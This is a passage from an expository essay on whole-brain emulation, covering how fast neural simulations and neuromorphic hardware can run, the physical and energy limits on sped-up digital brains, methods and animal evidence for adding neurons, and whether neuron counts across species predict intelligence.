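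The cerebellum model runs surprisingly fast for its size. Lu and colleagues describe the cerebellum as regular and repetitive, with few synapses per neuron, which probably let the programmers keep most of the spike traffic local. The model also used steps of 1 millisecond, ten times as long as the test model's, so the processors had to exchange spikes less often.

CerebroSim, the run with 100 trillion synapses, can't go in the table because Feng and colleagues report about 2,900 seconds of computation but not how much brain time it covered. The whole-brain network ran about 3.8 times faster on four times as many nodes (18,432 instead of 4,608). A network with half as many neurons ran only 5.7 times faster on eight times as many nodes. Larger models give each node more to do between messages, so they can use more nodes before communication limits their speed. Human-scale simulations may therefore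 still get a good deal faster on bigger machines, though they now run very slowly.

### Circuits that behave like neurons

Engineers can build a circuit that behaves like a neuron instead of having a computer calculate what the neuron does. In the BrainScaleS system, a capacitor stands in for the neuron's membrane, and the circuit sends out a pulse when its voltage reaches a threshold. The circuit's time constant depends on the size of the capacitor and the currents that charge and drain it. According to *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017), the designers made these time constants about 10,000 times shorter than a real neuron's. If a neuron's membrane takes 10 milliseconds to lose most of its charge, the circuit takes about 1 microsecond.

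BrainScaleS solves no equations, so the question of how many steps a neural event needs doesn't apply to it. The whole network runs at the same speed whether it has ten neurons or a hundred thousand. In one second it covers 10,000 seconds, or almost three hours, of brain time. *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) still gives 10,000 as the nominal speed-up. BrainScaleS is the best evidence that a speed-up of this order is physically possible for something resembling a network of neurons, and it uses quite old chip technology.

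The networks are small, however. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) describes a silicon wafer 20 centimetres across that holds 384 chips, with up to 200,000 neurons and 43 million synapses in total, or only about 215 synapses per neuron. Engineers can join several neuron circuits to make one neuron with up to 14,000 synapses, but then a wafer has room for only about 3,000 neurons. The standard patch of cortex has seven times as many synapses as fit on a wafer, and the team ran an adapted version of it. The successor, BrainScaleS-2, has 131,072 synapses per chip, and Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the full patch would need more than 2,000 chips.

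Another drawback of analogue circuits is that no two are manufactured quite the same, and some don't work at all. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023) describes how the builders designed the system to tolerate such faults, and how they tested a wafer with a chain of neuron groups that pass a volley of spikes along. A modeller also can't switch a wafer to a better neuron model when biologists find one, as they could with software, because the circuit imitates only one kind of neuron.

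BrainScaleS can't be slowed to the speed of a real brain because its small capacitors and large currents can't produce the long time constants of real neurons, as *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) points out. It always runs between 1,000 and 10,000 times faster. *The Operating System of the Neuromorphic BrainScaleS-1 System* (2020) therefore gives low priority to connecting it to sensors or robots. At a speed-up of 10,000, the one second a robot arm takes to reach for a cup would be almost three hours of simulated time for the network.

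### Why a larger brain must run more slowly

A neuron's signal has to reach its target on time. Suppose the model has a delay of d seconds between two neurons, and their circuits are L metres apart in the computer, with signals that travel at v metres a second. At a speed-up of S, the computer has only d/S seconds of real time to deliver the spike. So

L / v ≤ d / S, which means S ≤ d × v / L.

Doubling the distance signals must travel halves the greatest possible speed-up. A computer twice as large in each dimension would have eight times as much room for neurons but could run at most half as fast.

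Bostrom's limit of 110 litres, for a brain whose parts must exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, follows the same rule. Each leg of the journey can take 5 milliseconds. At 120 metres a second, a signal covers 0.6 metres in that time, and a sphere 0.6 metres across has a volume of

(π / 6) × 0.6³ ≈ 0.11 cubic metres.

If signals travelled at the speed of light, the sphere would be 1,500 kilometres across, with a volume of 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres. Bostrom gives a volume of 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, though the exponent is missing from AI Impacts' copy. That volume corresponds to a sphere about 1,050 kilometres across and signals travelling at 70 per cent of the speed of light, close to their speed in optical fibre.

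This dwarf-planet-sized brain would think no faster than a person. A faster version would have to be smaller, because the 10 milliseconds are measured in the brain's own time. At a speed-up of 1,000, the two signals have only 10 microseconds of real time, so the sphere can be no more than about a kilometre across. At 10,000 the limit is 105 metres, and at a million it is one metre. Bostrom's figures for size and speed are each correct, but no single machine could reach both.

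How large is the effect in a computer that somebody might build? Network equipment often adds more delay than the half a microsecond that a signal needs to cross a 100-metre hall by fibre. Feng and colleagues measured 1.07 microseconds for a message to make one hop between nodes of LineShine, the supercomputer that ran CerebroSim. These are the resulting limits on speed-up:

| Delay in the model | 100 metres of fibre | One network hop |
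|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms (shortest in the standard test) | 200 | 93 |
| 1 ms | 2,000 | 930 |
| 50 ms (between distant areas of a human brain) | 100,000 | 47,000 |

The figures in the last column are best cases. A message may need several hops, and assembling it and then looking up the synapses also takes time. Even the best case rules out a speed-up of 10,000 on ordinary networks if nodes have to exchange spikes with delays of a millisecond or less.

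### Keeping neighbours together

The shortest delays set the limit only if they belong to neurons at opposite ends of the machine. In a living brain, short delays mostly belong to neurons that are close together, and a computer can copy this arrangement. Suppose engineers lay out the simulated neurons in the same pattern as in the brain, but enlarged so that 15 centimetres of brain becomes 100 metres of computer. Every distance is then 670 times greater. Signals travel about 67 million times faster in fibre than at the typical 3 metres a second of long nerve fibres. The speed-up can therefore reach

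67,000,000 / 670 = 100,000

for long and short connections alike. By this reckoning, the limit for a 100-metre machine is the 100,000 in the table's bottom row instead of the 200 in its top row. Switches and network cards spoil the picture somewhat, since the time they take doesn't shrink when two processors are neighbours. The cure is to put neurons with short delays on the same chip, where their spikes needn't cross a network.

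By a rough estimate, even BrainScaleS hardware could stay within this speed-of-light limit. A wafer module with its support electronics measures 50 by 50 by 15 centimetres, and a hundred trillion synapses would need about 2.3 million modules. Stacked without gaps, they would form a cube 44 metres wide. Light in a fibre would cross it in 0.22 microseconds. At a speed-up of 10,000, that is 2.2 milliseconds of simulated brain time, well below the delay between distant brain areas. The estimate leaves out cooling, access for repairs and the enormous volume of traffic between wafers, any of which might make the design unworkable.

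The software for the marmoset simulation already exploits neighbourhoods by placing parts of the same brain area on processors with fast links between them. In an example from Feng, Zeng and colleagues, spreading a spike then took one slow transfer instead of three. The software also synchronised all the processors only once every 20 steps, so they didn't have to wait for each other at every step. If a spike arrived late, the program took the affected neurons back to the moment when it should have arrived and recalculated them. These methods made the marmoset model run up to 1.4 times faster than it did on the original simulator. The gain was 10 per cent at most on the standard patch of cortex, where neurons connect at random and there are no neighbourhoods to exploit.

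In a blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Anders Sandberg divides the time a signal takes to cross a system by the time its parts take to complete one cycle of work. This ratio is between about 0.1 and 10 for a human brain and around 0.3 for a microprocessor. In a machine with a much higher ratio, the parts would do a lot of computation between messages. Sandberg suggests organising such a machine as a hierarchy, in which small groups of parts work closely together at high speed and exchange results with other groups more slowly. The machine could be any size, but it might resemble a research institute more than one fast researcher, because most of its parts would have to use outdated information about the others.

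### What the electricity would cost

The Graphcore chips used 13 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) for each synaptic event, meaning the delivery of one spike to one synapse. If a human brain has 100 trillion synapses and each receives one spike a second, running it in real time takes

10¹⁴ × 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ J = 1.3 × 10⁶ J a second,

or 1.3 megawatts. A living brain manages on about 20 watts, roughly a 66,000th as much. At a speed-up of 1,000, the same events happen in a thousandth of the time, and the power rises to 1.3 gigawatts. Epoch AI (2026), in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, puts the largest one in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. With all of its electricity, a digital brain could reach a speed-up of about 720. A speed-up of 10,000 would take 13 gigawatts, the output of a dozen or so large nuclear reactors.

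Even these figures are probably too low for present hardware. Schöfmann and colleagues measured only the power that the chips drew, not the host computer's, and their small network needed no external memory or long-distance links. The figure for neuroAIx, which included external memory and the rest of the circuit board, was 48 nanojoules. That would raise the real-time total to 4.8 megawatts before cooling. The simulated synapses also didn't learn, and learning would add work at each one.

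The power needed also depends on how often neurons fire. Those in the test fired 3.2 times a second. A chip probably uses nearly as much power when its neurons fire less often, so the energy per event could be up to three times higher at one spike a second. But Lennie's estimate for the human cortex was only one spike every six seconds, which would mean fewer events. These corrections partly cancel, so a megawatt or a few megawatts is a reasonable estimate for running a point-neuron brain in real time on chips like these. Neurons with detailed branches would need much more.

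Better hardware should reduce the energy needed. Simulations of the standard patch used 9.9 microjoules per event on ordinary processors in 2018, about 750 times as much as the Graphcore chips use now. The comparison is loose because teams measure different parts of their machines, but energy use has clearly fallen. Much lower figures are possible, since the brain runs on 20 watts and handles 100 trillion events a second, which is about 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per event. If a computer matched that, a speed-up of 1,000 would need 20 kilowatts and a speed-up of a million would need 20 megawatts. Fast circuits may not be able to match it, however, because they generally use more energy per operation than slow ones, and the brain shows only that slow circuits can be this efficient.

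### The limits that physics sets

Erasing a bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. This minimum, known as Landauer's limit, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The Graphcore chips use enough energy per synaptic event to erase 4.6 trillion bits at this limit, so chips could in principle become far more efficient. If an event required erasing 1,000 bits, which seems more than enough to add two numbers, a human-sized brain at Landauer's limit would need 0.3 milliwatts in real time and 290 watts at a speed-up of a million. A computer could in principle go below the limit by using reversible operations, which erase nothing, although it would still have to erase bits to correct errors. Reversible circuits release less heat when they run more slowly. In one design that Sandberg considers, slowing the circuits to 3 per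 cent of full speed cuts the heat to a thousandth.

Removing the heat is a more immediate problem. A sphere of radius R that produces P watts per cubic metre can radiate no more than its surface allows, and setting the two equal gives

R = 3σT⁴ / P,

where σ is a physical constant and T is the surface temperature. Sandberg assumes 100 watts per cubic centimetre, similar to a present-day processor. Even at 3,600 kelvin, near the point where molecular matter melts, the sphere could be only 29 centimetres in radius. At 350 kelvin, a temperature that real chips can survive, the radius would be a fortieth of a millimetre. Any large, fast machine therefore has to pump coolant through its interior. The pipes take up space, which pushes the processors apart and lengthens the delays between them.

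Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, had earlier worked out the limits that known physics sets on computers. Storage is no obstacle, since molecular memory might hold 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. At 12 bytes per synapse, a human brain's 100 trillion synapses would fit into a cube about an eighth of a millimetre wide. Molecular parts could perform at most around 10¹⁵ operations a second, 500,000 times the rate of a 2-gigahertz clock, because faster switching takes more energy than the chemical bonds can withstand. If such a machine needed the same 8,150 cycles per step as the Graphcore chips, its speed-up would be about 12 million. But a spike with a delay of 0.1 milliseconds would then have to arrive within 8 trillionths of a second, and light travels only 2.5 millimetres in that time. The processors that exchange such spikes, and their cooling,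 would have to fit into a space the size of a peppercorn.

At the opposite extreme, a computer could be as large as a solid object can get without collapsing under its own gravity. Sandberg calculates that a sphere of diamond could have a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, about one and a half times the Earth's. Light would take 65 milliseconds to cross it, slightly longer than a signal takes to cross a human brain over typical nerve fibres. A single brain that filled this sphere would therefore have to run a little slower than a person to keep its signal delays human-like relative to its speed of thought.

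## How neurons and connections could be added to a working brain

A programmer can enlarge a simulation like CerebroSim by adding randomly wired neurons, because the simulation has no memories or skills to damage. An emulation of a particular person would be much harder to enlarge, because the new neurons would have to join circuits that already recognise faces and form sentences, without disrupting those abilities. Nobody has such an emulation to experiment on, but engineers already enlarge trained artificial networks, and biologists have produced animals with extra brain cells.

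### What a new neuron needs

A new neuron needs inputs that carry useful information and connections to neurons that can use its output. Adding a million neurons, each with 1,000 incoming and 1,000 outgoing synapses, means choosing a partner and a strength for up to two billion synapses.

They also have to avoid upsetting the neurons that are already there. A cortical neuron receives a great deal of excitation and nearly as much inhibition, and it responds to the small difference between them. Suppose a neuron gets 1,000 units of excitation and 950 of inhibition, which leaves 50. If new neurons add 10 per cent to the excitation alone, the difference becomes

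1,100 − 950 = 150,

three times what it was. Repeated across a whole area, this could cause a seizure. New excitatory neurons therefore need matching inhibitory ones, or the existing synapses have to adjust.

Finally, a new neuron needs experience to learn from. The olfactory bulb, which handles smell, is one of the few places where a mouse's brain adds neurons throughout life. Wallace, Wienisch and Murthy (2017), in *Development and Refinement of Functional Properties of Adult-Born Neurons*, watched such neurons under a microscope in living mice. The neurons responded to smells soon after they arrived. Over the next three weeks, most came to respond to fewer smells and a minority to more. When the mice lived with more varied smells, the new neurons stayed strongly responsive for longer. A working circuit can thus absorb new neurons, at least where it has evolved to do so. The adult cortex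 gains practically none, so it may lack a comparable way to fit them in.

### Widening an artificial network

Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens solved a simpler version of this problem in 2015 with a method called Net2Net. An artificial network consists of units that multiply their inputs by adjustable weights, add up the results and pass on the total, or pass on zero if the total is negative. Suppose a unit receives inputs of 1 and 2, with weights of 3 and 1. It passes on

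(1 × 3) + (2 × 1) = 5.

If its outgoing weight is 4, it contributes 5 × 4 = 20 to the next unit. Now duplicate the unit, incoming weights included, and halve the outgoing weight of each copy. Together the copies contribute

(5 × 2) + (5 × 2) = 20.

The network has one more unit but gives exactly the same output for any input, because the copies always pass on the same value. The method also works with c copies if each outgoing weight is divided by c, as *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) explains. Engineers call such a change function-preserving.

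Two identical copies of a neuron are no more useful than one, however, because training changes them in the same way. According to *Exact Network Surgery* (2026), engineers usually make the copies differ by adding a little noise to the weights, so the enlarged network behaves slightly differently from the original. Normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside many modern networks, also make the match inexact.

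Engineers can instead add units that have no effect at first. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows that if a new unit's outgoing weights are all zero, it can compute anything without affecting the network's output until training changes those weights. A simple unit that passes on a value h through an outgoing weight v contributes v × h. Training changes v by an amount proportional to h, and the incoming weights by an amount proportional to v. If v is zero and h is not, training changes v first and then the incoming weights. If the incoming weights are also zero, h is zero and none of the weights ever change. *Exact Network Surgery* is largely about avoiding such cases.

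*Successive Capacity Growth* (2026) enlarges an image-processing network by adding an attention head, a component that determines which parts of an image to combine. The new head starts with a copy of an existing head's internal weights, so it already computes something sensible. Its output weights start at zero, so at first it doesn't affect the rest of the network.

None of this guarantees that the larger network will become better. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) argues that an unchanged output is a poor basis for choosing between widened language models when little computing power is left for training. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026) proposes a measure of the working capacity that growth adds, but says nobody has yet shown that the measure predicts later performance.

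A network's earlier training may also affect how much it gains from added neurons. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) finds that further training helps less if the original model had already trained for a very long time. An adult brain, with decades of experience, might likewise gain less from new neurons than a young one. This is only a guess, because brains learn very differently from language models.

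The same study notes that stacking, which builds a deeper network out of copies of the original, works well in practice although it changes what the network computes. Further training repairs the damage. Few people would let their own minds become much worse, even briefly, though a company can accept this in a language model.

### Why spiking neurons are harder to copy

In a simulation without noise, Net2Net's method would work for spiking neurons too. Two identical neurons with identical inputs spike at the same instant, so their half-strength synapses together have the same effect as the original neuron's synapses. This works even in a network with feedback, if the programmer also halves the strength of the synapses that copied neurons form on each other.

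Copies of neurons must diverge to be useful, but this can cause problems. A small difference between two copies has only a small effect on the output of most artificial networks, but in a brain it can prevent a spike. Suppose a burst of spikes from one group of neurons raises another neuron's voltage by 10 millivolts, just enough to make it spike. An engineer duplicates the group and halves the strength of its synapses, so each copy's burst now adds 5 millivolts. If the two bursts arrive together, the neuron still spikes. If they arrive 10 milliseconds apart and the membrane's time constant is 10 milliseconds, the first 5 millivolts have shrunk to 1.8 when the second burst arrives. The total is then only 6.8 millivolts, so the neuron does not spike.

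Feedback would spread any difference the additions made, and because brains are probably chaotic, the enlarged brain's spikes would soon differ everywhere from what they would have been. Engineers therefore couldn't check the operation by comparing outputs, as they can with Net2Net. They would have to test whether the person still remembers, speaks and behaves as before.

Learning causes another problem, because synapses might change by a fixed amount or in proportion to their strength. Take a synapse of strength 4 that an experience would raise to 4.4, and replace it with two synapses of strength 2:

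| | If each synapse gains 0.4 | If each synapse gains 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Original synapse, strength 4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Two copies, strength 2 each | 4.8 in total | 4.4 in total |
| New silent synapse, strength 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

If synapses strengthen by a fixed amount, the copies learn twice as fast as the original. If they strengthen in proportion to their current strength, the copies learn at the right rate, but a silent synapse can never become active. Real synapses probably follow neither rule exactly, and different types may follow different rules. Zanichelli and colleagues include plasticity rules among the many features whose importance for a faithful emulation is still uncertain, but these rules are essential for an enlarged brain.

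### Copies, silent neurons and a second childhood

An engineer with a working emulation could duplicate a region of cortex and let the copies diverge. The new neurons would already have sensible connections, because they would inherit the old ones. At first the person would gain little except reliability. If the two copies made independent random errors, averaging their outputs would cut the typical error by a factor of √2, or about 29 per cent. The person would gain a new ability only if the copies specialised. To achieve this, the engineer would need to know how neighbouring areas come to do different jobs during development, and whether competition between synapses in an adult would make the copies specialise or leave them doing the same work.

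Adding silent neurons is safer at the start, because the person's thinking doesn't change until the new synapses strengthen. But the engineer has to choose the neurons' inputs. Random inputs may give them nothing useful to pass on, and choosing better ones would require knowing the rules by which connections form in a developing brain. The engineer would also need a plasticity rule that strengthens useful synapses from zero, stops them from growing too strong and leaves old memories intact. The adult cortex may also not rewire easily. In rats, dissolving the mesh around neurons restored a youthful capacity for rewiring, and an emulation might need a similar change, at some risk to what it has already learned.

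The most radical method would be to simulate a brain's development from before birth, with more neurons from the start. The brain would wire itself, so nobody would have to choose two billion synapses by hand. But the engineer would need to know far more about development than for either of the other methods: how precursor cells divide, how young neurons find their places, how axons find their targets and which synapses the brain prunes. A scan of an adult brain records the outcome of these processes but not their rules. The simulated child would also need a body, real or virtual, and people to bring it up. At a speed-up of 20, a twenty-year childhood would take one year. The result would be a new person, so this method can't enlarge an existing person's brain.

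### Animals born with extra neurons

The animal experiments mostly resemble this third method, because biologists usually add the cells before birth or soon after. The best-known case of improvement involves ARHGAP11B, a gene that only humans have. In a developing brain, it makes certain precursor cells multiply, which leads to more neurons. In 2021, Lei Xing and colleagues in Dresden reported on mice they had bred to carry the gene. The mice had a larger neocortex and more neurons in its upper layers, which exchange many signals with other parts of the cortex. The difference lasted into adulthood. According to *Human-specific gene makes mice smarter*, an account by the researchers' own institute, MPI-CBG, the mice had more flexible memories and were less anxious in four behavioural tests.

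The mice's lower anxiety complicates the finding, since a bolder mouse may explore more and so seem to learn better. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* summarises experiments in which the gene increased the number of precursor cells in ferrets, and enlarged and folded the cortex of marmosets. The marmosets were fetuses, so they provide no evidence about behaviour.

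*Human SERPINA3 induces neocortical folding and improves cognitive ability in mice* reports a similar effect from another human gene. The mice grew a thicker cortex with folds, which a mouse's cortex normally lacks, and with more neurons in the upper layers but not in the deep ones. Their cognitive abilities also improved. A third gene, SRGAP2C, gives neurons in the upper layers more excitatory and inhibitory synapses. Mice that carry it learn better in a task that depends on the cortex, so extra connections may improve learning without more neurons.

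A different way of adding neurons had worse effects. In *Overproduction of Upper-Layer Neurons in the Neocortex Leads to Autism-like Features in Mice*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2014) injected the drug XAV939 into the brains of mouse embryos about two weeks after conception, which briefly made precursor cells multiply. The mice grew up with surplus excitatory neurons in the upper layers of the neocortex, groomed themselves excessively and behaved abnormally towards other mice. In The Transmitter's *Surplus of neurons spurs autism traits in mice*, outside researchers said the case was incomplete. Ofer Yizhar wanted to see whether blocking the same pathway would reverse the effects, and Dan Feldman said much more work was needed to find out what was wrong with the circuits.

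Later experiments with the same drug tested the animals' senses:

| | Vision | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Fang and Yuste | Merkler and colleagues |
| Treated and untreated mice | 8 and 8 | 16 and 11 |
| Task | Notice that a striped pattern has rotated | Notice a burst of noise |
| Treated mice, compared with untreated | Noticed smaller rotations | Missed more sounds and reacted more slowly |

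Fang and Yuste (2017), in *Overproduction of Neurons Is Correlated with Enhanced Cortical Ensembles*, counted 186 neurons in a typical patch of a treated mouse's visual cortex, about a fifth more than the 154 in an untreated mouse's. The individual neurons were no more selective than usual, but they formed more ensembles (groups that repeatedly become active together), and the ensembles for different patterns overlapped less.

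The mice had learned to lick left or right depending on whether stripes were vertical or horizontal. Fang and Yuste then rotated the stripes by 15 to 25 degrees and took a drop in correct licks as a sign that a mouse had noticed. Correct licks fell more in the treated mice. These mice may have seen more sharply, or they may have been less willing to treat a slightly different pattern as the same, which would fit the autism-like behaviour better. Fang and Yuste acknowledge that the drug probably affects circuits in many ways and that they haven't established how it changes behaviour.

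*Developmental overproduction of cortical superficial neurons impairs adult auditory cortical processing* (Merkler, Ip and Sakata, 2025) found that excitatory neurons in the treated mice's auditory cortex fired less than usual, in silence and in response to sounds of 40 to 70 decibels, so the extra neurons evidently didn't produce a stronger signal. Earlier work on these mice suggests why the outcome is hard to predict. At 18 days old, they had an unusually large number of mature synaptic spines and larger electrical responses than normal, but by two months the number of spines had fallen and the responses had shrunk. More inhibitory neurons had also gathered in the upper layers, even though the drug doesn't make the brain produce more of them. The growing brain had apparently adjusted to restore its balance, and the adult brain reflected that adjustment as much as the original surplus of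 neurons.

Some people also have a surplus of neurons. *Mechanisms of brain overgrowth in autism spectrum disorder with macrocephaly*, a review, cites a study that found 67 per cent more neurons in the prefrontal cortex of autistic boys. That study examined only seven boys, and other studies differ on which cells are more numerous and where. Many autistic people are highly intelligent, so this isn't evidence that extra neurons make people less capable. It does suggest that we can predict little about what extra neurons will do from their number alone.

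### Human cells in rodent brains

In *Forebrain Engraftment by Human Glial Progenitor Cells Enhances Synaptic Plasticity and Learning in Adult Mice*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2013) improved mice's learning by adding glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, instead of neurons. They put human glial precursor cells into the forebrains of newborn mice whose weak immune systems wouldn't reject them, as the review *Human astrocytes* describes. The cells spread through the cortex and hippocampus, and many became astrocytes, star-shaped glia that regulate synapses. These astrocytes grew as large and complex as they do in people, and they touched more synapses than mouse astrocytes do, according to another review, *Modeling and Targeting Neuroglial Interactions with Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Models*. The mice's synapses transmitted more strongly and strengthened more readily with use, and the mice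 learned better. Grafts of mouse glia had no such effect, so the benefit came from the cells being human rather than from having more cells.

Most large brain simulations leave out glia, so they couldn't reproduce this result however many neurons they had. Such grafts are also easy to overinterpret. *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice* links human glia carrying a mutation that causes Alzheimer's disease to better memory, and urges caution in interpreting such a complex experiment.

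In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* (2022), Revah, Gore and colleagues grew small balls of human cortical tissue from stem cells and implanted them in the touch area of newborn rats' brains. The tissue grew to fill about a third of one hemisphere. It received working connections from the rat's brain, and some human neurons responded when the researchers moved the rat's whiskers. The human neurons could also influence the rats' behavior. The team made these neurons sensitive to light and rewarded the rats with water for licking while blue light activated them. After 15 days of training, the rats had learned to lick in response.

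This experiment is the closest anyone has come to fitting a large block of new cortex into a living brain. The implant could respond to sensory input and influence behaviour, but the rats didn't become noticeably more capable in general tests. They were also newborns, whose own connections were still forming, so the experiment doesn't show that an adult brain could use such a block.

### Whether an emulation would be easy to improve

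Bostrom lists editing among the main advantages of digital minds. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, he also suggests making neurons more or less excitable, another change that is quick in software but difficult in living tissue. Because software can be copied quickly, an engineer could try each change on a copy without risking the original.

Hanson expects much less from editing. In *The Age of Em* he assumes that people will learn to run emulations long before they understand how the higher-level parts of a mind work. They would find some useful tweaks by trial and error, but they wouldn't understand minds well enough to redesign them. His society of emulations therefore gets its best workers mainly by copying talented people.

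Bostrom's claim is about how easily someone can try a change, and Hanson's is about how often a change will help, so they conflict less than they seem to. The drugged mice support Hanson's claim, since nobody could have predicted from the number of added neurons that the mice would see better and hear worse. Artificial networks are some evidence against it, since engineers double a network's width without knowing what most of its units do, and the larger network often performs better after training. But the engineers have vast amounts of data and a numerical score to train towards. There is no such score for a person's judgement or character, and damage to either might take months to notice.

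The computing needed for each trial also limits what trial and error can achieve. With chips as efficient as Graphcore's, the data centre Colossus 2 would have enough electricity to run about 700 human-sized brains at once in real time. If new neurons needed a year of experience to become useful, it could test about 700 designs a year. That is few for a search among billions of possible synapses, so Hanson is probably right about early emulations. Cheaper computing would allow more trials, but knowing how synapses learn would help more, because it would rule out most bad designs before anyone ran them.

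## Whether brains with more neurons are more intelligent

Nobody has enlarged a digital brain and tested the result, so evidence on whether extra neurons help has to come from living brains. Animals with more neurons in the cerebral cortex tend to solve harder problems, and people with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. But species and people also differ in many other ways, so it is hard to tell how much of their ability comes from the number of neurons.

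### What a test score can compare

An IQ score compares a person's result on a test with the results of others of about the same age. The average is 100 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread, is 15. Someone who scores 130 did better than about 98 per cent of people. The scale only ranks people against each other, so this score doesn't mean they are 30 per cent more intelligent than average.

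*Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* points out that biologists have no equivalent test of general ability that works across species. Even a simple task can favour one animal over another. In *The Meaning of Brain Size*, Schoenemann (2010) gives the example that a visual puzzle with sweets as the reward would suit people better than dogs. A dog might fail because it couldn't solve the puzzle or because it didn't want the sweets.

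Some tasks reduce this problem by measuring how an animal improves. In a "learning set", the animal chooses between two objects, only one of which earns a reward. Once it reliably picks the right one, the experimenter brings out a new pair. An animal that has worked out the rule needs only one try with each pair, because the first choice reveals the answer. The test measures how quickly the animal gets better at learning new pairs. Schoenemann reports that absolute brain size predicts a species' performance better than brain size relative to the body does. Similarly, *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* cites comparisons in which self-control and a combined score from several other tasks were strongly related to absolute brain size.

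### Brain size and body size

By absolute size, elephants and whales rank above people. Biologists long avoided this result by using the encephalisation quotient, or EQ:

EQ = actual brain mass / brain mass expected for a mammal of that body mass.

People have the highest EQ, at around 7, but EQ fails to explain the abilities of some other animals. The African elephant's is 1.3, about the same as a squirrel's. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than gorillas, although gorillas are more capable.

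Schoenemann shows that animals with a similar EQ, the ratio of actual brain size to the size expected for the body, can have very different amounts of spare brain tissue. A cotton-top tamarin, a very small monkey, has an EQ of 1.8, and a chimpanzee has an EQ of 1.7. But the tamarin's brain is 4 grams heavier than expected, while the chimpanzee's is 167 grams heavier. The chimpanzee therefore has about 40 times as much spare brain tissue, which may be what allows complicated thinking. A mind without a body has no EQ, so comparing a digital brain with living ones requires absolute numbers.

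A correlation between neuron count and intelligence across species could still partly reflect something else that comes with a large body. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* that body size accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in the number of forebrain neurons across mammals and about 90 per cent among primates. Large animals also tend to live longer, which gives them more time to learn. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* reports that body size predicted mental ability even better than brain size did in one comparison of primates, though it describes the data on ability as inaccurate and incomplete.

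### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

Until about twenty years ago, scientists mostly had to guess neuron numbers from brain size. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent then introduced the isotropic fractionator, which turns brain tissue into a uniform soup. As *All brains are made of this* describes, it relies on a detergent that breaks down the outer membranes of cells but leaves their nuclei intact. The count takes four steps:

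1. Preserve the brain with chemicals and cut it into pieces.
2. Grind each piece in the detergent, which releases one nucleus from every cell.
3. Mix the nuclei evenly into a known volume of liquid and count those in a few tiny samples.
4. Add an antibody that attaches to the nuclei of neurons, and count the proportion it marks.

Suppose a piece of brain yields 100 millilitres of liquid with 2 million nuclei in each millilitre, and the antibody marks 60 nuclei out of every 500. The piece contained

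100 × 2,000,000 × 60/500 = 24 million neurons.

Mixing is the method's main advantage because neurons are packed unevenly in a brain, so a count from a few thin slices may not represent the whole.

Counts like these revealed that primates fit far more neurons into a large brain than other mammals do. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, give formulas for predicting the number of cortical neurons, N, from the mass of the brain in grams, M:

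- primates: N = e^17.125 × M^0.933;
- whales and even-toed hoofed animals such as giraffes: N = e^17.052 × M^0.600.

A primate brain ten times heavier therefore has 8.6 times as many cortical neurons, while a giraffe-type brain ten times heavier has only 4 times as many. Most of the figures below are counts from one or a few animals:

| Species | Brain mass | Cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 5.6 billion |
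| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 3.2 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 16.3 billion |
| Giraffe | 700 g | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion |
| Baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion |

A rhesus monkey has as many cortical neurons as a giraffe, though its brain is less than a seventh as heavy. People have the most cortical neurons by a wide margin, followed by chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel argues that the absolute number of cortical neurons, regardless of brain or body size, explains how mammals rank in intelligence.

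### The elephant's extra neurons

Before anyone had counted an elephant's neurons, Herculano-Houzel originally proposed that ability depends on the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) then reported 257 billion neurons in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human total, with nearly all of them in the cerebellum. By the combined count, the elephant should be far more intelligent than a person. The team concluded that only the cortical neurons explain why people are more capable.

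This may well be right, but they revised the hypothesis after seeing the elephant result, so the elephant isn't a strong test of the new version. They leave out the cerebellum because most mammals have about 4 neurons there for every neuron in the cortex, while the elephant has 45. They suggest the extra neurons handle the trunk or very low-pitched communication. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* offers some support for the trunk explanation. A trunk contains about 90,000 separate bundles of muscle. African elephants, which pinch objects with the tip of the trunk, have a relatively larger cerebellum than Asian elephants, which wrap the trunk around objects.

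If this explanation is correct, an animal can gain more than 200 billion neurons and mainly become better at controlling its trunk. Enlarging the cerebellum of a digital brain might likewise improve its movements without making it better at mathematics.

### Does a pilot whale have more cortical neurons than a person?

In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014), Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues reported 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, almost twice as many as in people. They concluded that cortical neuron numbers can't explain why people are more capable than whales. If their count is right, it is strong evidence against Herculano-Houzel's hypothesis.

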